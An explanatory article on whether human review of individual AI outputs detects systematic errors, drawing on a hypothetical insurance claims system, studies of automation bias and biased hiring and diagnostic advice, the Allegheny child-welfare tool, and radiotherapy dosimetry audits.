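# Human review of AI outputs and the detection of systematic errors

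## What systematic errors are and why checking single outputs can miss them

Human review of AI outputs means people examining what an AI system produces, usually before the output takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The most common form of review is *case review*, in which a person checks one output at a time and accepts, corrects or rejects it. A reviewer's decision to depart from the output is called an *override*. Case review suits mistakes that differ from one output to the next. It is much less clear that case review reveals a mistake the system makes repeatedly for the same reason, because a reviewer who looks at one output does not see the repetition.

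### Three faults in one claims system

A hypothetical insurer covers storm damage to houses. Its system reads the claim form and photographs, looks up the wind speed at the address, estimates the repair cost and proposes a payment or a refusal. A claims handler then approves the proposal or changes it.

The insurer's policy covers damage from winds of at least 55 miles per hour, but someone typed 65 into the system's rules, so the system rejects every claim from storms with wind speeds between the two. A data field that should hold the number of nights a household spent in a hotel returns zero whenever the booking company's records fail to load, so the household gets nothing towards its hotel bill. The model that estimates repair costs was trained mostly on photographs of modern houses, and its estimates for old houses with lime plaster are about £400 too low on average. Old houses are a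 *subgroup*, a set of cases that share a feature and may share an error.

The system also makes ordinary mistakes. A shadow in one photograph looks like damp and makes the estimate too high, while glare in another hides a crack and makes the estimate too low.

### Systematic and random error

Measurement science distinguishes systematic from random error by how each behaves when a measurement is repeated. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic measurement error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. In the same vocabulary, random error varies unpredictably, and metrologists generally assume that its expected value is zero. IUPAC's *systematic error*, an entry in the terminology of the international chemists' union, defines the error as the mean of infinitely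 many measurements of the same thing minus the true value.

For the old houses, the error on any one claim is *b* + *r*, where *b* is the constant shortfall of £400 and *r* is scatter that varies from claim to claim, with a standard deviation of, say, £900. No handler could pick out the shortfall on a single claim, because it lies well inside the scatter. Over 100 such claims, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks by a factor of √100, to £90, while the shortfall stays at £400 and is easy to see.

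This works only if somebody knows what each repair should have cost, because an error is a difference from a reference value. Under the JCGM definition, that value may be the true quantity, a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty, or a value fixed by convention. Claims handling has rough counterparts to the last two. A builder's final invoice serves as the standard for the repair estimate, though its uncertainty is not negligible. The figure of 55 miles per hour is correct by convention, because the contract fixes it.

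Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the same separation to AI models. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two terms, error = bias² + variance. On a multiple-choice test, bias is the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to switch between options. They chose tasks with well-defined targets because bias exists only relative to a target. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, so on long tasks a second run may expose a good part of what goes wrong. However, bias can make up a smaller share of the error without shrinking in amount, and an error that repeats on one question may not recur across cases. A claims model could give the same wrong figure for one house every time and have no fault in common with any other house. It could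 also give widely varying figures for old houses only, which is a recurring fault even though no two of the errors are alike.

Engineers who build control systems for machinery and process plants sort failures by origin instead. Their basic standard, IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), separates random hardware failures, which occur at a random time as hardware degrades, from systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, describes a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause"; only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or the like removes it. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, attributes random hardware failures to wear and tear and systematic failures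 to errors in specification and design. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the IEC definitions mystifying and the one for random hardware failure incomplete. He gave the example of stray photons that alter a bit in memory, which is hard to class as degradation and even harder to class as a design fault. The definitions date from 2010; IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, adds entries for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

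The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, makes two points about systematic failures that are important for AI review. Repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and anyone can reproduce the failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. Overriding an AI output is a repair without modification. A handler who pays a wrongly refused claim corrects the result for one household but leaves the wind-speed threshold of 65 unchanged. Anyone can then reproduce the refusal by submitting a test claim with a wind speed of 60.

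The two traditions do not always agree. If a worn moisture meter reads five points low on every visit, a metrologist would call the error systematic because it is constant, while a safety engineer would call it a random hardware failure because wear caused it. A useful definition for reviewing AI outputs draws on both traditions. A *systematic error* recurs whenever certain conditions hold, because its cause lies in the model, the data or the procedure. A *random error* varies from case to case without a common cause, so it tends to average out. The meter's error is systematic under this definition because its readings enter the claims system as data.

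### What a reviewer needs in order to see the error

A reviewer can detect some systematic errors from a single output, because something else in front of them contradicts it. Other errors become visible only when someone compares several outputs. A third kind can be detected only by comparing an output with a correct answer obtained independently of the system. A case with such an answer is called a *reference case*.

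Each of the three faults in the claims system can fall anywhere in this scheme, depending on circumstances unrelated to its cause. A data fault or a model fault, for example, might show in single outputs or only in comparisons.

| Fault | A single output is enough if | A comparison of outputs is needed if | An independent answer is needed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 65 instead of 55 | the screen displays a wind speed of 60 and the handler knows the policy | the screen displays only "no storm at this address", but one office still runs the correct rules and pays claims from the same storm | the screen displays only "no storm at this address" and every office has used 65 from the start |
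| Hotel nights return zero | the hotel bill is in the claim file | the bill goes elsewhere, but the share of households with zero nights jumps on the day of a software update | the bill goes elsewhere and the records fail to load for a few households, scattered over all dates and offices |
| Low estimates for old houses | the photographs show a collapsed ceiling and the estimate is £40 | the shortfall is modest, but the same photographs yield a lower figure when the record gives an earlier year of construction | old and modern houses get similar estimates, although old ones cost more to repair |

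Comparing outputs may not reveal an error, as the threshold shows. If an analyst plots refusals against wind speed across all offices, the refusals stop abruptly at 65. Any threshold would produce an abrupt stop somewhere, so the analyst has to check the policy to see that this one is in the wrong place. Similar average estimates for old and modern houses are even less help, because they look like equal treatment.

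Even when comparing outputs would reveal a systematic error, someone has to make the comparison, and the way the data are presented affects whether anyone does. *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, a University of Michigan news report by Gilbert, describes studies in which students received data on sex, performance and pay from a hypothetical company that discriminated against women in all ten departments. Half the students saw all the data in one large table, and the other half, who saw the departments one after another, were much less likely to spot the discrimination. *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action* (Cordova, 1992) examined the same contrast between aggregate and sequential data. The students judged salaries, not AI outputs, and Gilbert gives no effect sizes, so the studies cannot be used to predict how much a claims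 handler would miss. But a claims handler's working day resembles the sequential condition, because the handler sees cases one at a time, with other work in between, and gets no table of them at the end.

### Reviewing cases, patterns and rules

Two other kinds of review cover what case review leaves out. In *aggregate review*, a person examines many outputs together, through rates, comparisons or patterns. In a *rule audit*, a person examines the instructions, definitions, thresholds and answer keys that produce or judge the outputs. An auditor of the claims system would look for the policy clause that justifies the number 65. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point about operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, quotes at length. She argued that a person cannot check in real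 time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A wrong threshold is even harder for the handler to catch, because the computer is following its rules perfectly.

How well case review works depends on *reviewer sensitivity*, the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty output recognises the fault. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every output scores 100%. Calculating it also requires knowing which outputs were faulty. One way to know is to use a *planted fault*, a known error put into the material or the system to test whether reviewers find it.

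High sensitivity is not enough to reveal a systematic error. Suppose the hotel records fail to load for 200 households a year, the bills are in the files, and twenty handlers share the work and recognise the fault 70% of the time. They correct 140 claims, and the other 60 households lose money. Each handler meets the fault only about once in five weeks and has good reason to treat it as a one-off, so it goes on to affect another 200 households the next year. An organisation that counts overrides as successes would think its review was working well.

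Reviewers also miss faults that they could have recognised. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite available evidence against it, and experiments have found it in several professions. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first norm of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will be easy to enforce, because proving that a reviewer over-relied on the system requires knowing the right decision, which is often difficult or impossible.

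The words "available evidence" limit what counts as automation bias. A handler who ignores the hotel bill in the file may well be showing it, but a handler who passes an estimate that is £400 too low is not if nothing in the file suggests a higher one. A course on automation bias would not change the second handler's decision. *Blind review*, in which the person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, removes the machine's influence and may help in both situations. It will not help if the handler prices repairs from the same guide to modern materials that shaped the model. This would be a *shared error*, one that two checkers, human or machine, tend to make or miss on the same cases.

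In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state flatly that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that output review does not detect. Their position paper is about agents, systems that carry out many steps with little direction, and it recommends supervising them while they run. That makes sense for an agent about to delete the wrong files, but it would not help with the old houses, because watching the model produce its estimate does not give the reviewer the builder's invoice.

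### Layers of oversight, and three separate achievements

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful division of oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means monitoring the system over many tasks and recalibrating, redesigning or retraining it, or changing the work around it, to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. Information can pass between the layers, and different people may staff each one. EDPS limits its paper to real-time oversight because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect. But it also warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that well-trained users overlook.

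The layers differ chiefly in the action each can take, and systemic oversight is the one that can take the actions that end a systematic failure, by the IEC's account. But an overseer who can retrain a model must also be able to see that it needs retraining. Gaube and colleagues make the availability of relevant information the first precondition of successful monitoring, ahead of noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and they observe that some signals "emerge only at aggregate levels". The low estimates on old houses don't show even in the aggregate, so a systemic overseer with a dashboard of average payments would miss them, just as the handler does.

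Human review can therefore "find errors" in three senses. A reviewer may catch a wrong output, recognise a pattern of wrong outputs, or identify the cause of the pattern, and none of these guarantees the next. A handler who pays a refused claim has caught a wrong output. Someone who notices that the overturned refusals all involve winds between 55 and 64 has recognised a pattern, but still has to trace it to its cause, the 65 in the rules.

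The last step is short in that example but not with the old houses, where the shortfall might come from the model, from a price list that lacks lime plaster, or from instructions that lead customers to photograph the ceiling but not the walls. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models applied to classroom transcripts, addresses the same difficulty. It starts from the premise that one overall error figure can result from the choice of model and prompt, from biases that many models share, or from transcripts and rubric items that are hard to judge. The study therefore crosses these factors and estimates how much of the variation in error each accounts for. This narrows the search for a cause, but even if prompts account for a large share of the variation, the estimate does not identify which sentence in the prompt causes the errors.

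A rule auditor may also find the 65 before anyone has noticed a wrong refusal. The auditor will then know what causes the error and when it applies, but not which households it has harmed. Finding them requires a *look-back*, a re-examination of past cases after a systematic error is discovered.

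## What happens when people review the outputs of a faulty system

Experiments on faulty AI advice usually measure whether people follow the advice, and seldom whether they recognise that its errors are systematic. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a reviewer who doesn't follow bad advice may have recognised a pattern, judged one case well, or ignored the AI.

### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

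*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which the researchers told reviewers about the fault rather than leaving them to discover it. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To simulate a job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. To simulate a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

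In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The screen displayed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, so users of the generic system could see plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

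The professionals followed the generic system just as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the results for whole groups. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. The fair system removed that tendency, and the generic system turned it into discrimination against women. The generic system also put Italians at a disadvantage, and the fair one did not remove the nationality bias.

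Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to disregard a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and contrast it with automation bias. The result is a problem for any organisation that judges its review by how often reviewers override the system. These reviewers frequently departed from the advice, but apparently not when it was discriminatory, so the bias still affected their decisions.

Two features of the experiment may have discouraged participants from correcting the systems. First, most participants would have earned more by following either system than by making their own choices, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two (91.7% against 84.5% for the banking versions, in cross-validation), so people paid by results had a reason to follow it. Second, the fault was a breach of a fairness norm rather than a poor prediction, so professionals who wanted to correct it had to put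 fairness above performance. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that in their jobs they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on how decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which would add some review of overall patterns to their review of individual cases.

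### Hiring advice with an undisclosed preference

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested people who did not know about the fault. They recruited US residents online, told them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time, and obtained usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Other raters had already judged the four qualified candidates' work histories to be of similar quality. With only three places for these four candidates, every participant had to favour one group, and the researchers recorded which.

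Participants first completed one scenario without advice, then three with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the preferences of three real language models on a résumé-screening task. The severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one group.

| How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did, high-status jobs | How often people did, low-status jobs |
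|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severe, their choices were 9 to 15 percentage points less biased than the AI's. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concludes in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious.

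However, the gap at the severe level is weak evidence that anyone noticed. If people noticed nothing, but followed the AI four times out of five and tossed a coin the fifth time, they would favour white candidates 90% of the time under one severe condition and 10% under the other, almost exactly what happened with high-status jobs. The coin-tossing model fits the moderate level less well, where it predicts 69% and Wilson and colleagues observed 75%.

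The design also gave participants very little chance of finding the moderate bias. Each person saw only one scenario at each level, and any choice of three from four good candidates is lopsided, so a lopsided recommendation was not a sign of error. The bias existed only across hundreds of scenarios, so a more careful reviewer would have found nothing more to object to. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article by the study's team, claims that people cannot adequately identify or mitigate AI biases. The experiment supports the claim about mitigation but is weaker evidence about identification, because the researchers afterwards asked participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations, not about whether they favoured a group.

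Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. A system can therefore still influence reviewers who have a low opinion of it. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI did not help explain participants' choices, although that analysis was exploratory.

Wilson and colleagues also found a systematic error in their own study. The first wave of participants had seen neutral and moderate recommendations in the wrong proportions, an error that is hard to see on a single screen. The team discarded 429 scenarios as a result.

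### Recruiters who softened a bias they could not see

Online volunteers with four minutes per job may not represent recruiters well. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. Since 2023, recruiters there have seen a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip, before they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The study covered 58,765 jobs over 27 months, and recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them.

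The two researchers measured gender parity by dividing the chance that an available woman was selected by the chance that an available man was. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that women are under-represented. If Jobindex had contacted the candidates at the top of each list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 among candidates contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 among those contacted by recruiters who checked it.

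This result is more encouraging than that of either experiment, but it needs an explanation. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they could not have seen that a recommendation favoured a man. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters still saw names and photographs. They also observe that gender parity improved as recruiters looked more closely, from the candidates they viewed to those they clicked on and those they contacted. Perhaps the recruiters valued qualities that the model undervalued and that women had more often, and so reduced the bias without knowing it existed.

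The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it is the weaker evidence. Recruiters made that choice job by job, often based on the job's difficulty and sector, so the two sets of jobs probably differ. The ratio also compares all available women with all available men, whether or not they suit the job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove an error. A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while those the recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters' selection evidently removed part of the disparity.

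Jobindex never retrained the recommender during the 27 months, so human review did not change the model. The ratio for its top candidates rose gradually, but Kaya and Bogers suspect that this was because the mix of CVs had changed.

### Explanations and warnings

An explanation of how a model reached its answer might give reviewers the information that these participants lacked. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, according to the medical news service MDedge. The clinicians read nine written cases and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI's predictions came with explanations for 226 clinicians and without them for the other 231.

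Some of the models were systematically biased by design. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not make up for the loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Showing reviewers the cause of the fault did not solve the problem here or in the European experiment with bankers and recruiters.

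Later work has not shown explanations to be a general remedy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, review studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of explanations on the joint performance of people and AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The study measured how much an explanation adds to generally useful advice, so it provides little evidence about whether an explanation would help people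 detect a bad model.

Three years earlier, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had examined the simpler question of whether people copy an AI's repeated error when they can see that it is wrong. They had 169 psychology students classify 60 images of fictitious tissue by judging whether each contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised 85 of the students. It was right about 50 images and wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of those ten appeared among the first ten images, so these students received only correct advice at first.

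Students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of the ten images on average, against 0.69 for students without it. The advice roughly tripled the errors, but the assisted students still corrected nearly four-fifths of the faulty outputs. The number of errors varied widely among these students, with a standard deviation of 3.17, which implies that a minority copied many of the AI's errors while most copied few or none. Students who made more errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful.

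In a second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, and about half of the participants had the AI's advice. Everyone then classified another 25 images without it, and those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. A later paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, similarly reports that people who repeatedly use biased AI become more biased themselves, across several tasks and algorithms. Reviewers who gain experience with a faulty system may therefore learn its errors instead of eventually spotting the pattern, which is an argument for blind review by people who have not been working with the system.

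The 2026 paper tested whether warnings protect people against an AI's errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced copying more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, people who received both a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Whether the AI produced false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

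The professionals in the European experiment received a far more specific warning but still followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A student who distrusts the label can check it by looking at the cells again, but looking again at two applicants' ages, incomes and interview scores does not show which of them will add up more numbers. A warning seems to help only if a closer look at the case can reveal the error.

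### The zeros in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each one, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scores a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or higher, it labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

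The tool had a fault similar to the one with hotel nights in the hypothetical claims system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, including information about families' past contact with child welfare. They later recalculated the inputs and compared the score each worker had seen with the score the worker should have seen. The two were usually the same or close. Some mismatches had causes other than the fault, such as investigators later identifying a different adult as the perpetrator.

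De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. Workers screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool displayed as mandatory and 57% of those that it wrongly displayed as mandatory. Because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, the difference between correctly and wrongly labelled cases is somewhat larger than nine percentage points.

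Workers did better still when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated cases screened in from this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the tool displayed, even when the score for removal from the home was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a clear pattern of correction only in the top band.

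De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this success to the workers' access to the raw material. The workers heard the call themselves, and they could open the administrative system, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. They also knew how to read those records, since they had made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers raise the open question of whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

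The workers may not have detected the errors. A worker who ignored the score and listened to the caller would also make decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one. After the tool was introduced, the share of high-risk cases that workers screened in rose from 58% to 71%, so they did not ignore it altogether. But they may have given it only a little weight and relied mainly on their own judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct what the faulty tool would have displayed for calls before August 2016, so they had no baseline for how workers treated the same kind of case without a score.

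The county's reviewers corrected many individual cases, but nothing in the paper suggests that those corrections led anyone to discover the zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that the glitch came to light some time after the tool's introduction, without saying when or who found it. They say that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the values of its inputs, which implies that workers had not. The researchers could see the error because they could compare thousands of live values with recalculated ones.

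Showing workers the inputs might also have backfired. A worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" might have checked the records and found three, or might have trusted the zero and not checked. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, and the evidence on explanations is too mixed to be confident of the better one.

### Conditions that help reviewers correct a repeated fault

Reviewers corrected the most errors when the case contained evidence against the output and they knew how to interpret it. Both conditions held for the tissue images and the families' records, but not for Wilson's equally qualified candidates. Review designers therefore need to consider what information reviewers will have besides the AI's answer. A summary produced by the same faulty query won't help, because it will contain the same error.

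Evidence and skill are not enough, though. Jabbour's clinicians had professional training and a written case to consult, and a biased model still made their diagnoses worse. This may be because the task was difficult. Pneumonia and heart failure can look alike, and a clinician who is unsure has more reason to rely on the prediction than a student who can count coloured cells. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's over-reliance on decision aids, while holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

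The direction of the error may also matter. The child-welfare workers corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high, perhaps because missing a case of abuse is the worse mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with calculation errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In the tissue experiments, where nothing was at stake, the direction made no difference. How well reviewers catch one kind of error is therefore a poor guide to how well they catch the opposite kind, and a review that catches overpayments, for example, may well miss underpayments.

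Reviewers can also examine much less than is available to them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use AI agents to write code, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because an agent's code is hard to review, some of them treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves much reading, but a fault that the tests do not cover gets through every time.

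These conditions come from comparing studies that also differ in the people, the task, the pay, the size of the fault and the underlying facts. Researchers experimentally varied only the warnings and the explanations. The Allegheny case is a reasonable basis for giving reviewers the raw records, but no one has shown how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from the workers' earlier experience.

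### Knowing when a system errs, and being able to say so

People can learn where a system is unreliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal and colleagues, describes this knowledge as a mental model, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which labels each input *x* by whether the person trusts the AI's answer (T) or does not (F). A claims handler whose model assigned F to every old house would have grasped the pattern of low estimates. In practice, people build these models over many interactions and get them partly wrong. Bansal and colleagues report that mental models can greatly improve how well a person performs with an AI, but that an updated AI may no longer fit what its users have learned to expect.

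A person may perform better without being able to describe the pattern. Vicente and Matute (2026) discuss a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong's team believes the clinicians had intuitively learned the model's criteria. If people can learn a model's criteria this way, they may also come to sense where it fails without being able to put it into words. That would help them with the next case, but an engineer needs a description of the conditions under which the system fails.

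Few studies seem to ask participants to describe the system's fault. Wilson and colleagues asked how good and how important the recommendations were, and Vicente and Matute (2023) asked how accurate and trustworthy the AI seemed. We can't tell from those answers whether a participant could have said "it prefers white candidates" or "it is wrong when the mix is 40 to 60". The tissue experiment would have been ideal for asking this, since the fault followed a simple rule and most students corrected most instances of it. Dhanorkar and colleagues find a similar gap in oversight research generally, which they say is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks.

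The omission matters because people also react to repeated errors without understanding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. A claims handler might similarly begin to second-guess every estimate, including the accurate ones for modern houses. The handler would then override more estimates, which an observer could easily mistake for vigilance, even though the handler might not know that only the estimates for old houses were faulty.

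## Testing the system against known answers, as radiotherapy and clinical laboratories do

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score because the families' records contained the right information. When nothing in the case contradicts the output, reviewers need another source for the right answer. Radiotherapy departments and clinical laboratories test their equipment on tasks with known correct results and compare the output with those results. Two British accidents from the 1980s show how a systematic error can last when nobody does this.

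### Two radiotherapy accidents

In February 1988 the Royal Devon and Exeter hospital fitted a new radioactive cobalt source to one of its treatment machines. Physicists have to measure how much radiation a new source gives out, because the length of every treatment depends on that figure. The figure at Exeter was wrong, and patients on the machine received 25% too much radiation. The UK government's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting*, a review of incident reports, puts the number of patients affected at 207 over five months and notes that nobody calibrated the beam independently.

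In a debate printed in Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament, local MP Tony Speller described how the error had lasted so long. Patients complained that the treatment burned them, and some nurses told doctors, but the complaints never reached a consultant. By Speller's account, the hospital rechecked the machine in July and still missed the error. On 12 July the health authority agreed to join a national check of equipment, which found the error.

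The North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary made the opposite error, and it lasted nine years. Until 1982 staff calculated doses by hand and usually placed the radiation source 100 cm from the patient's skin. At other distances, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, technologists followed an unwritten procedure and applied a correction factor. In the autumn of 1982 the hospital began to use planning software, which made it easier to give isocentric treatments, in which the machine turns around a point inside the body and the skin is usually less than 100 cm from the source. The software already corrected for the distance, but the technologists assumed that they still had to apply the factor, and a physicist agreed.

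In a simplified calculation, the treatment time at *d* cm is multiplied by (*d*/100)² because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. Applying this correction twice delivers only (*d*/100)² of the prescribed dose, which is 81% at 90 cm and about 71% at 84 cm. The error therefore differed between patients but followed a fixed rule. The UK government's review reports underdoses of 5% to 30% among 1,045 patients, while the IAEA gives an upper limit of 35%.

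If a second technologist had checked every one of these plans, they would have started from the software's figure, applied the same correction and reached the same answer. This check would have caught arithmetic mistakes but missed the systematic error for nine years, and each agreement would have made the procedure look more reliable. At Exeter, a second calculation of a patient's treatment time would also have started from the wrong dose rate.

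Something similar happened in Panama in 2000. Staff at a hospital entered data about shielding blocks in a new way, and the planning software, without warning, calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. Oncologists noticed that some of the patients harmed by the error had unusually prolonged diarrhoea. The physicists checked these patients' charts case by case, but they found nothing abnormal and did not question the computer's calculations.

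The North Staffordshire error was discovered in 1991, when the hospital installed a new planning computer whose plans disagreed with the old ones. The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* reports that the physicist who had made the mistake in 1982 found it herself. She evidently could recognise the error, but for nine years she had no second set of plans to compare with the first. Patients could hardly have alerted her, because too little radiation causes no recognisable symptoms and some tumours return even after correct treatment. The IAEA counts 492 patients with local recurrences that the error could explain.

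### External dosimetry audit

In an external dosimetry audit, someone from outside the hospital measures the dose that a machine delivers and compares it with the dose the hospital says it should deliver. The auditor uses independent instruments and a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient.

Clark, Aird and colleagues (2015), in *Radiotherapy dosimetry audit*, describe several levels of audit. The simplest measures the beam under standard conditions, sometimes with small detectors that the hospital irradiates and returns by post. Others compare the doses predicted by the planning software with those measured inside a phantom. In an end-to-end audit, staff scan the phantom, plan its treatment and treat it as if it were a patient. In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory maintains the national standard for radiation dose and audits new techniques, a trials group audits hospitals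 that take part in clinical trials, and hospitals audit one another through a regional network.

The first national audit ran from 1987 to 1991. Misson, Palmer and colleagues, in *National radiotherapy dosimetry audit in the UK*, put the number of centres at 62, although Clark and colleagues say 64. The auditors found a linear accelerator with a calibration error of more than 5% at two centres, and errors in the planning system at nine, such as wrong source data or a wrong correction for lung density. The audit also exposed the error at Exeter.

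National averages would not have revealed these faults. Across 61 cobalt beams, the measured dose differed from the stated dose by 0.2% on average. A wrong calibration is a systematic error within one hospital, but errors at different hospitals vary in direction and largely cancel out in the average. An AI supplier that reports average accuracy across all its customers could similarly overlook one badly configured installation.

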